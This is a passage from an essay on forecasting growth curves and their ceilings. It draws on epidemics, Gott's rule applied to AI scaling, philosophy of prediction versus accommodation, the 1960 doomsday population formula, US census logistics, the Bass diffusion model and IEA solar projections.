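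In the model, a lockdown moves the epidemic gradually from one exponential growth rate to another. Cases peak and decline if the second rate is negative, but keep growing, only more slowly, if it is positive. The curve bends during the transition in both cases. In AI trends, a similar bend could be a trend break or the approach to a peak, and data from the transition fit both. Castro and colleagues add that logistic and Gompertz curves can't represent growth that slows without stopping. An analyst who compares only an exponential with a logistic is therefore liable to mistake any slowdown for a ceiling.

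Better data did not remove the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate a complete, error-free set of cases, with settings under which the lockdown would fail, and then fitted the model to the growth phase. The fit still left a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed and a wide range of possible paths. The fitting method had to estimate the amount of noise rather than assume it was zero. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

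Data from after the peak improved the model's fit but not every forecast. The model's most likely forecast from the real data up to April 18 went wrong after about two weeks. With data up to May 9, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by around three months.

### What else can inform a ceiling

We can learn so little about a ceiling from the early curve that a credible estimate has to use other information. A physical limit is the clearest kind. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and in the simplest model it begins to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/*R*₀ of the population has been infected, where *R*₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That fraction is 67% if *R*₀ is 3 and 33% if it is 1.5. But early estimates of *R*₀ for a new disease are highly uncertain, as Sandberg and colleagues note. The oil forecasts had a similar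 weakness, because everybody knew there was a limit but nobody knew how much oil people would eventually be able to extract at a price worth paying.

Economic limits can stop a trend well before physical ones do. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the air speed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of engine, but predicting that the record would stand also required judging that no country would pay to develop the next type.

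Knowledge of the process can help even when it does not give the ceiling directly. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Brazil's 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks, found that estimates of the final number of cases settled down only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and they become scarce from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers fixed the turning point at a plausible date in advance, the estimates converged as they added data.

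Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling. They drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages probably make the method look better than it is, because the analysis allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Individual estimates were also much less certain than the average, and they varied slightly more when the growth rate was known.

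Alexander thinks AI forecasters understand how data centers work and what they cost, but don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger models keep getting better. The time-horizon trend isn't based on a model of the process that produces it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the horizons' exponential growth is a purely empirical pattern.

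### How long a trend of unknown cause may last

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as the default for forecasting a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the median forecast is another seven years. He puts the chance that it will end within two years at 22%.

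The figure comes from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. If something has lasted for a time *A*, the rule gives the probability that it will last at least a further *Y* × *A* as

1 / (1 + *Y*).

Two years is two-sevenths of seven years, so the probability of lasting two more years is 1 / (1 + 2/7), or 7/9. The probability of ending sooner is 2/9, or about 22%.

Gott argues that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment in the life of the trend, and so is equally likely to be at any point in it. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this doesn't justify the prediction. The claim that half of all trends in progress are less than halfway through is true of trends of unknown age. Once the observer knows that this trend is seven years old, they should take the distribution of lifetimes they previously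 thought reasonable, remove lifetimes shorter than seven years, and rescale the rest. The result agrees with Gott's rule only if the chance of a trend lasting at least *T* years is proportional to 1/*T*. This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander assumes, though he admits he doesn't know what it means for AI.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that the trend ends within two years |
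|---|---|
| Alexander's: seven years old, chance of lasting *T* years proportional to 1/*T* | 22% |
| The trend began in 2012 and is 14 years old | 12.5% |
| The trend began with reasoning models in late 2024 and is two years old | 50% |
| Seven years old, chance of lasting *T* years proportional to 1/*T*² | 40% |
| Seven years old, all lifetimes up to ten years equally likely and none longer | 67% |

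Alexander concedes that the 2019 starting date is somewhat arbitrary. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and someone who thinks they began a new trend can defend the 50% as well as Alexander can defend the 22%. The last row is deliberately extreme, but it shows that a firm belief about how long such trends can last would override the rule completely.

Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. As a counterexample, he cites Gott's 1996 application of it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule implied a 10% chance of a win by 2005. Assuming the team had a 1 in 30 chance each year, like any other club, implied 26%, and they won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second method is clearly better because it accounts for there being a new championship every year.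 AI has time scales too. According to Alexander, the people who closely study data centers and chip supply expect that scaling can continue at its current rate for another few years. He offers the 22% to readers who don't trust them.

Retrodiction on AI alone is a weak test of the rule. In 2020, when the trend was one year old, the rule would have given it a 1 in 7 chance of lasting until 2026. It did last, but a single outcome with those odds isn't enough to refute the rule. A fair test would need many trends from many fields, including those that ended too early for anyone to record them.

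The 22% is also not the chance that AI will level off, because Alexander applies the rule to the time until the trend changes shape, and that change could be an acceleration. The rule can't supply a ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues observe that assuming the same kind of ignorance about a curve's height, instead of its duration, suggests a ceiling of about twice the present value, but they warn that real ceilings are often far higher. If a measure doubles every year, a ceiling at twice its present value would leave room for one more year of exponential growth, while the rule for durations suggests seven more years and a 128-fold increase.

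## When recovering the past counts as evidence

Suppose an exponential fitted to years one to four correctly predicts years five and six. Most people would trust it more than an exponential fitted to all six years, even if the two curves were identical. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether that extra trust is justified.

Philosophers say a theory "accommodates" the data used to build it and "predicts" any other data it fits. A hindcast falls between the two because the person who chose the curve has usually seen the held-out values.

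### Prediction and accommodation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins with William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, while Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes Whewell's view look obviously right. One person watches 99 coin tosses that show no pattern, then lists the results and predicts heads for toss 100. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person about toss 100, because 99 correct guesses in a row are so unlikely by luck that she must have a reliable method.

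Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Both people will then continue the pattern, and we trust them about equally. A measure that has doubled every year for a decade is like the alternating coin, so an analyst who proposes an exponential after seeing all ten values is almost as credible as one who proposed it beforehand. A curve with one bend in 2019 and another in 2024 is more like the patternless sequence, and no one would have reason to believe it until its author had correctly predicted something with it.

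Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, think the danger in accommodation is overfitting, or fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If both propose the same theory, Penny's success is no reason to prefer hers. If the theories differ but we can calculate their Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) scores, her success is still no reason to prefer hers, because the scores already account for overfitting. But if we don't know what the theories are, or how Penny and Annie arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

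Anyone can check a published two-parameter exponential for overfitting, so Penny's kind of success matters more when a forecaster won't reveal the model.

The opposing view is that only the logical relation between theory and data matters. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary". He thought predictions looked special because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and those reasons provide the extra support. Colin Howson used the example of an urn to show that accommodated data can be excellent evidence. If 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn are black, that result both suggests and strongly supports the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black.

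The urn example depends on knowing in advance that every draw has the same chance of producing a black ticket, but nobody knows in advance that growth is exponential. John Worrall argues that data used to fix a free parameter support the resulting theory only if there is independent support for the general theory behind it. Two values fix both parameters of an exponential, so they are good evidence about the growth rate if growth is exponential, but no evidence that it is. Only further values can test the shape, whether they were observed before or after the exponential was proposed. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that the time order of theory and evidence matters.

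Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has a merit because accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated. A researcher who is still building a theory can adjust it to fit the data, but one who has staked their reputation on a forecast has a motive to adjust the data instead.

For a trend model with public data and code, Worrall's view seems right. Anyone can rerun the fit from any cut-off date and get the same result, whether the author first ran it before or after the later values came in. But readers can't tell from the code how many other models the author tried, so Hitchcock and Sober's worry still applies there.

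### The likelihood ratio

The evidence that a retrodiction provides for one curve over another is the likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the held-out values if curve A is right / probability of the held-out values if curve B is right.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on A against B after the test equal the odds before the test times this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the test doesn't change the odds, however accurate the predictions were.

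For a single held-out value, suppose that forecast errors in natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

ln LR = (B's miss² − A's miss²) / 2σ².

Let σ be 0.2, so that errors of about 20% are common. The held-out value is 98, the exponential predicted 100 and the logistic predicted 97. The likelihood ratio is 1.004 to 1 in favour of the logistic. Both forecasts were excellent, so the test was useless for choosing between them. If the logistic had predicted 50, the ratio would have been 286 to 1 in favour of the exponential, though with noisier data, at a σ of 0.35, it would have been only about 6 to 1.

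The gap between a logistic and its matching exponential, −ln(1 − *f*), limits how much evidence an analyst can expect from one such value. If the value lands exactly on the exponential and σ is 0.2, the likelihood ratio in favor of the exponential is 1.15 to 1 when the logistic would have been at 10% of its ceiling, 2.8 to 1 at 25% and about 400 to 1 at 50%.

These ratios are for a logistic with one particular ceiling. The claim that growth is logistic, with the ceiling unknown, is harder to test. The probability of the data under that claim is an average over the possible ceilings, weighted by how plausible each one was before the test. Suppose an analyst gives half the weight to ceilings so near that growth should already have slowed sharply, and half to ceilings so distant that the logistic is still practically an exponential. A held-out value on the exponential all but rules out the near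 ceilings. But that value is just as probable under the distant ceilings as under the exponential, so the likelihood ratio for "exponential" over "logistic" is only about 2 to 1, even if the measurement is perfect. If the analyst began with odds of 9 to 1 that there is a ceiling somewhere, the odds should still be about 4.5 to 1. A second value on the exponential soon afterwards would add very little, because the first has already all but ruled out the near ceilings.

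### What the analyst already knew

An analyst who knows that a measure kept rising through 2025 is unlikely to propose a curve that flattens in 2023, even when fitting it without the last two years of data. The same knowledge can influence the analyst's choice of starting date, since dropping a few early values that don't fit the trend may make an irregular record look steady.

Knowing the past data can also influence the choice of measure. METR needed old models to test its time-horizon method, so when it introduced the measure it could already see how horizons had changed over the preceding years. If they had shown no pattern, far fewer people would now be fitting curves to them.

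Hindsight is hardest to correct when it affects which trend gets studied. If 1,000 measures of technology each had an even chance every year of continuing to grow at their old rate, about 31 would do so for five years in a row. People would write about those 31, and hindcasts of all of them would favour continued growth, even though each would still have only an even chance of lasting another year. An analyst couldn't detect this by testing the 31 more carefully, because the missing evidence is in the other 969.

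*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a fraud that uses similar arithmetic. An investment manager tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. He then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats this with the rest. If he starts with 10,240 people, after ten months ten of them will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

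### Trying many models

Data mining can give honest researchers a similar result. Bailey and colleagues study this in backtests, which simulate how an investment strategy would have performed on past prices. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. For a strategy with no skill, the ratio estimated from one year of data is approximately a draw from a standard normal distribution. The best of *N* independent draws has an expected value of about

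(1 − γ) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*eN*)),

where *Z*⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching value of the standard normal distribution, and γ is about 0.577. With ten strategies, the best can be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, though all ten are worthless.

A longer record reduces the risk of finding a false pattern, but only slowly. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent versions will almost certainly find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 on that data. A model with just seven on-off settings has 128 versions. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices that contained no pattern, then searched 8,800 trading rules for a monthly one. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero.

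The formula also applies to comparisons of growth curves. An analyst with 40 versions of the same hindcast can calculate Diebold and Mariano's ratio for each. If the two curves are equally accurate and the 40 results are independent, the ratio most favourable to the analyst's preferred curve will average about 2.2, above the usual significance threshold of 2. In practice the versions share most of their data. If they amount to only ten independent tests, that average falls to about 1.6, still most of the way to the threshold.

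Bailey and colleagues, like Inoue and Kilian, don't think holding out data solves this problem. They want researchers to report how many versions they tried, and they praise an alternative they call model sequestration. In their example, David Leinweber and a colleague named Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. An AI forecaster could do the same with almost no effort, because developers release new models so often.

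### World population and the doomsday of 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. They published it in *Science*:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is almost exactly a hyperbolic curve. The reasoning behind it was that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth. The typical miss was about 7%, which is remarkable for three parameters and data of that quality. The formula gives an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, though Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect one.

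The three researchers also calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own uncertainty at about 10 years. Those figures assume the formula is right. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

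Their backcast went much further. For a million years ago, the formula gives about 200,000 people. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Edward Deevey, also in 1960, estimated 125,000. The formula does worse for 10,000 BCE, where it gives 16 million, about four times the usual estimate. Roodman treats the population figure for that date as uncertain by 100% either way, so poor data can't explain the whole error. The formula also puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Critics of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, later used backcasting to challenge its time-horizon curve.

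The forecasts seemed to do well at first. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-up articles in *Science* includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The next table adds a rival forecast that a sceptic could have made in 1960, a plain exponential that starts from that year's population of 3.0 billion and grows at the 1950s rate of about 1.9% a year.

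| Year | Actual population (billions) | Doomsday formula | Exponential from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 9.3 |

Ordinary exponential growth was closer than the doomsday formula every time, so being "ahead of schedule" was never evidence for the formula over the exponential. A likelihood ratio calculated in 1987 would have favoured the exponential. The formula's followers checked it against reality but didn't check whether a more ordinary model did better.

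They were also looking at the population's size when they should have looked at its growth rate. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.7% in 1968 and 2.5% in 1987. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. By 1987 it was well below the rate the formula required, although the population was still above the curve. A trend break that shows in the growth rate within a few years can take decades to show in the level. On November 13, 2026, when the formula predicted an infinite population, the world had roughly 8.3 billion people.

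### The United States census

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made the opposite bet. They fitted a logistic to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and published it in 1920. In its final form the curve was

*y* = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.03133*x*)),

where *y* is the population in millions and *x* is the number of years since 1780. The inflection point falls in 1914, just after the data end, and the ceiling is 2.1 times the last value used. Both are typical of early logistic fits.

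This was a genuine forecast, since Pearl and Reed made their calculations in 1919, before the 1920 census results were available. It did well at first, coming in 1.6% too high for 1920 and only 0.3% too low for 1930. For 1940 it was 3.7% too high, and Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, fitted a second logistic that included the three new censuses and had a lower ceiling of 184 million.

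The table compares both curves with the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. It also includes two simple projections that anyone could have made from the 1900 and 1910 censuses. One continues that decade's 21% growth, and the other adds the same 16 million people every decade.

| Year | Census (millions) | Logistic of 1920 | Logistic of 1940 | 21% per decade | 16 million per decade |
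|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 106 | 107 | | 111 | 108 |
| 1930 | 123 | 122 | | 135 | 124 |
| 1940 | 132 | 136 | | 163 | 140 |
| 1950 | 151 | 149 | 144 | 197 | 156 |
| 1960 | 179 | 159 | 153 | 239 | 172 |
| 1970 | 203 | 168 | 160 | 289 | 188 |
| 2000 | 281 | 185 | 174 | 512 | 236 |

Up to 1950, the first logistic missed by about 2% on average, compared with 17% for the exponential. That was strong evidence against exponential growth, and the conclusion has held up. Even in 2000, the logistic's proportional error was smaller than the exponential's.

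But it was poor evidence for the ceiling. A logistic is nearly straight around its inflection point, so a straight line with no ceiling missed by an average of only 3% over the same four censuses. From 1960 onward the straight line was much closer than the logistic, and by 1970 the population had passed both ceilings that Pearl and his colleagues had calculated. If they had compared their curve with a straight line in 1950, they would have seen that thirty years of accurate forecasts had barely tested the ceiling.

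The second logistic also shows how an improved fit can make a forecast worse. Its typical error across the 16 censuses from 1790 to 1940 was 0.88 million, against 1.37 million for the first curve. But its forecast for 1950 was 5% too low, while the first curve's was less than 2% too low. The Depression had slowed growth in the 1930s, and much of that slowdown was fitted as the approach to a ceiling, shortly before the baby boom.

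Pearl and colleagues could explain such a failure, because they had always said that a population would stay on its logistic only if there was no serious change in the climatic, biological, economic or social conditions of its growth. After such a change, they would calculate a new curve. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost any miss can count as evidence that conditions have changed. It also makes the ceiling much less useful to a planner, who needs to know what will happen if conditions do change. A logistic that the Texas A&M page fits to the censuses through 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million.

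### Where each observation falls in the forecast range

David Roodman's model of world economic output is a modern relative of the doomsday formula. It allows for chance, which makes a more informative test possible. Simplified, the model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + δ + random shock,

where *y* is gross world product, the total value of goods and services produced in a year. The parameter *B* determines how strongly growth depends on size, *s* sets the scale of that effect, and δ is a constant rate of appreciation or depreciation. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data for 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55. Setting δ and the shocks aside, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, and output becomes infinite in finite time. The median date is 2047.

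Roodman fitted the model to the whole record and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the starting point. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. He recognised that this check was circular, since the later data had helped to set the parameters, so he repeated it one date at a time, fitting the model only to earlier data. For 1820, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths.

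If the model were right, the 14 percentiles he calculated this way should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no relation between one and the next. Instead, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile. A run of three that high would appear somewhere among 14 independent values only about 1% of the time. All four values from 1990 onward were low. The model therefore underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades. Neither error is apparent from the close fit to the whole record.

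This method has an advantage over average error because it accounts for how uncertain each forecast was. A forecast that is 30% too low might be unremarkable after a century but alarming after ten years. The method also reveals runs of misses in the same direction. For AI, an analyst could apply it to each new model release and look for a series of low percentiles, which would be an early sign of a slowdown.

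However, it removes hindsight only from the parameters, because Roodman chose the form of the model in 2020, knowing that output had accelerated over thousands of years. He also reported how much his other choices mattered. When he started the data in 1 million BCE instead of 10,000 BCE and kept his other preferred settings, the median date of the explosion moved from 2047 to 2041. Using annual figures after 1950 as well, instead of one per decade, moved it to 2060. The choice of measure had a far larger effect. World population gave a median of 2175, and output per person gave a model in which the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

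In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a colleague of Roodman's explains the recent shortfall differently. In the growth models this colleague finds most plausible, new ideas become harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth exponential. These models don't imply that growth should have sped up after 1880. They produce accelerating growth if extra output leads to extra people, as it did for most of history, but in the last century or so, families in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer. A retrodiction that ended in 1800 would have found the older relationship intact, and no amount of held-out data from before that date could have revealed the coming change.

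## Adoption of products and energy technologies

Most households buy one washing machine and keep it for years, so first-time buyers eventually run out. Researchers who study how new products spread therefore know in advance that adoption will level off. They also have many completed adoption curves, so they can refit a model to the data available at each past date and compare the ceiling it predicts with the level adoption finally reached.

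### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the best-known model of first purchases in 1969. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, build it from one assumption about the people who will eventually buy a product but have not done so yet. The chance that one of them buys it this year is

*p* + *q* × *N*/*K*,

where *N* is the number of people who already own the product and *K* is the market size, meaning everyone who will ever buy it. Marketing papers often write the market size as *m*, but it is the ceiling of the adoption curve. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the chance that somebody buys without regard to what others have done, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures word of mouth, which gets stronger as the share of owners rises.

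Multiplying that chance by the number of customers left gives the year's sales:

new buyers = (*p* + *q* × *N*/*K*) × (*K* − *N*).

Lilien and colleagues give the example of a room temperature control unit with a *p* of 0.1, a *q* of 0.41 and a market of 16 million. The formula then produces these sales:

| Year | Owners at the start (millions) | Chance that a remaining customer buys | New buyers (millions) |
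|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 14% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 32% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 43% | 1.3 |

Each year the remaining customers become more likely to buy, but there are fewer of them, and from year five the second effect outweighs the first. If *q* is smaller than *p*, sales are highest at launch and fall afterwards, as they do for a blockbuster film. If *p* is zero and a few people already own the product, the model is a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of *q*.

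Multiplying out the brackets shows where the information about the market size comes from:

new buyers = *pK* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*K*)*N*².

When imitation is the stronger force, only the last term can make sales fall, and it is tiny while *N* is small. *K* is therefore hard to estimate from early sales, for much the same reason that the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from its early part. Lilien and colleagues note that all three parameters can be estimated from as few as four readings of total adoption, but they recommend taking the market size, *K*, from another source, such as a survey of purchase intentions, and using the sales data only for *p* and *q*.

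That advice makes a large difference in their example. An analyst has three years of sales data, with a small error in the third year, and wants to forecast how many people will own the product after year six. The true number is 12.9 million.

| Error in year-three sales | Fitted market size (millions) | Forecast of owners, market size fitted | Forecast of owners, market size known |
|---|---|---|---|
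| −5% | 11 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| None | 16 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| +5% | 35 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

The forecasts are 18% too low and 26% too high when the market size is fitted, but they miss by less than 4% when it is known. A survey estimate of market size can also be wrong, but its error does not depend on how early in the product's life the analyst conducts the survey.

### How the estimated market size moves

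Many analysts fit the market size anyway. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) investigated three odd patterns in the results. The estimated market size was often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. The coefficient of imitation tended to fall as analysts added later observations, and to be lower when the estimated market size was higher.

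The first pattern can mislead analysts who use such a fit. If they keep estimating a ceiling just above the latest figure, they will keep concluding that adoption is almost complete.

Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations, adding observations in the order an analyst would have received them. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by roughly 5%, the coefficient of imitation fell by 10% and the coefficient of innovation rose by 15%. If that relationship held over a longer period, a doubling of adopters would raise the estimated market size, which is the model's ceiling on adoption, by about 43%.

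The estimates may have drifted because the population grew, prices fell, or later buyers differed from earlier ones. To test whether the fitting itself caused the drift, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated adoption data from the Bass model, so that the model was correct and the true market size never changed. The estimates drifted about as much as they had for the real innovations.

In the simulations, under conditions typical of marketing studies, estimates of the market size and the coefficient of innovation could be 20% too low, and estimates of the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. A product with 16 million eventual buyers, for example, could be estimated to have only 12.8 million. The bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations and how far adoption was from its ceiling.

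Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the problem to ill-conditioning, which means that the data vary too little for the number of parameters being estimated. A small market with strong imitation and a large market with weak imitation can produce nearly the same sales for years, so both can fit the data about equally well. The errors in *K* and *q* offset each other over the observed years and stop doing so only later.

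For six of the innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more realistic, flexible versions of the model with extra parameters, but the estimates drifted more than before. They concluded that the problem was big enough to make long-term uses of Bass-type models problematic.

Ceilings fitted to early data can be too high as well as too low. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) used a more general model in which people differ in their inclination to buy and the Bass model is a special case. With simulated data and twelve real data sets, they found that the estimates could drift in either direction, depending on how skewed the true adoption curve was compared with a Bass curve. A forecaster therefore can't correct the bias by adding 20% or so to every fitted ceiling, because choosing the right correction would require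 knowing the shape of the whole curve in advance.

### Which curve forecasts best

A different S-curve might do better. In 1993 Peg Young published a comparison of nine growth curves on a collection of technology series. She proposed that analysts use the characteristics of their data to choose a curve before fitting anything, and did not recommend one curve over the rest.

Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam ran a more demanding test in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), using 17 models and 25 series on telephone penetration in 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and scored its forecasts for the next 10 or 11. The ordinary logistic, the Gompertz and a version called the local logistic forecast significantly better than more elaborate curves such as the extended logistic. The local logistic starts its forecast from the latest observation, as the random walk with drift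 does.

Choosing between the simple curves remained difficult. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam counted 29 models in the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. Using simulated data, they found that the right class was easier to identify than the best model. Averaging the forecasts of several plausible models tended to beat the individual models. Averaging suits AI trends fairly well, since an analyst can seldom justify picking one S-curve over the others.

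Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, drew four principles from the evidence. No single model is best for every process. Simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones. A fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to improve on. A model's short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether it is appropriate.

The third principle seems to contradict the advice to get the market size from elsewhere. This is partly because a forecast can be good even when its ceiling is bad, since errors in the ceiling and the growth rate partly cancel for a while. It is also partly because the records differ in length. Twenty years of telephone data may well include the inflection point, whereas a firm with a new product often has three or four years of sales. Meade's *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* lists the high uncertainty of forecasts made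 before the inflection point as a weakness of the whole approach.

The fourth principle needs the same qualification, since short-term forecasts made before the bend can't separate a logistic from an exponential.

Simple curves don't always perform best. Trappey and Wu (2008), in *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*, tested 22 products in Taiwan, from washing machines to internet telephone equipment, holding out the last five observations of each. Sixteen of the products had short life cycles and fewer than 20 quarterly observations. On these, Trappey and Wu report that the extended logistic, which has a moving ceiling, fitted 70% better than the ordinary logistic and the Gompertz. The comparison was not quite even, because they estimated the extended logistic's ceiling from the data but set the ceilings of the other two by trying several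 values and keeping those that fitted best. They argue that nobody could have set these two ceilings correctly with so few observations.

*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, a thesis from Iowa State University, compared six growth models on 22 cases of technological growth and on ten telephone companies' switch to electronic exchanges. It too found only a weak relationship between how well a model fitted the data and how well it forecast.

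In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) tested the logistic, Gompertz, Bass and log-logistic models on 25 technologies that were losing their markets to newer ones. The Bass and logistic models were consistently the best of the four, but over short horizons a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat them. MacRae also asked an online panel of 250 British managers to forecast some of the series by eye. Their pooled forecasts beat all four models when he showed them the data as a table, but were worse when he showed them a graph.

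As with the American population between 1920 and 1950, the straight line's short-run accuracy does not show where the trend would end. The trends for these technologies were heading for zero or close to it.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Fitted ceilings for consumer products tend to be too low by tens of percent. Forecasts that solar power's growth would level off were wrong by much more. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries, publishes long-range energy scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Its solar projections repeatedly showed annual capacity additions staying near their current level or falling, but additions rose year after year. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten ranks these projections second in a "hall of fame" of trends that people mistook for S-curves about to flatten.

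The outlooks of 2009 and 2012 show the size of the error. Capacity is in gigawatts (GW), and the figures for global installations are rounded.

| Outlook | Projected capacity | Average additions implied | Average additions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | From 23 GW in 2009 to 244 GW in 2030 | 11 GW a year | 40 GW a year, 2010–2016 |
| 2012 | From 67 GW in 2011 to about 600 GW in 2035 | 22 GW a year | 67 GW a year, 2012–2019 |

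The world passed 244 GW in 2016, fourteen years early, and reached about 600 GW around the end of 2019. The 2012 outlook projected twice the rate of additions in the earlier one, but this was still below the roughly 30 GW that countries had installed in 2011. It would have been correct only if annual installations had fallen immediately and averaged less than the 2011 level for more than twenty years.

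The agency replies to its critics that these scenarios are not forecasts. Its Stated Policies Scenario, called the New Policies Scenario before 2019, describes what would happen under the policies that governments have adopted or announced. The main scenario in 2009 assumed no new policies. If governments then introduce new subsidies or raise their targets, the outcome will differ from the scenario even if the calculation was correct.

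This is a fair point, because a projection that assumes fixed policy is tested only if policy stays fixed, and here it didn't. But fixing policy leaves out a feedback loop. Solar modules were getting cheaper quickly, which made it easier for governments to set higher targets, and the higher targets enlarged the market. The projection will therefore tend to be too low for any technology that improves while governments are supporting it. Somebody deciding how many power stations to build needs to know what will probably happen, so the critics were right that the scenarios made a poor baseline for that purpose.

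Extending the exponential would not necessarily have worked. Solar capacity grew by about 50% in 2009. The next table compares actual installed capacity with two simple paths from that year. One adds the same amount each year to reach the agency's 244 GW in 2030, and the other keeps growing by 50% a year.

| Year | Installed (GW) | Even additions to reach 244 GW | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
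| 2012 | 100 | 55 | 78 |
| 2016 | 300 | 97 | 390 |
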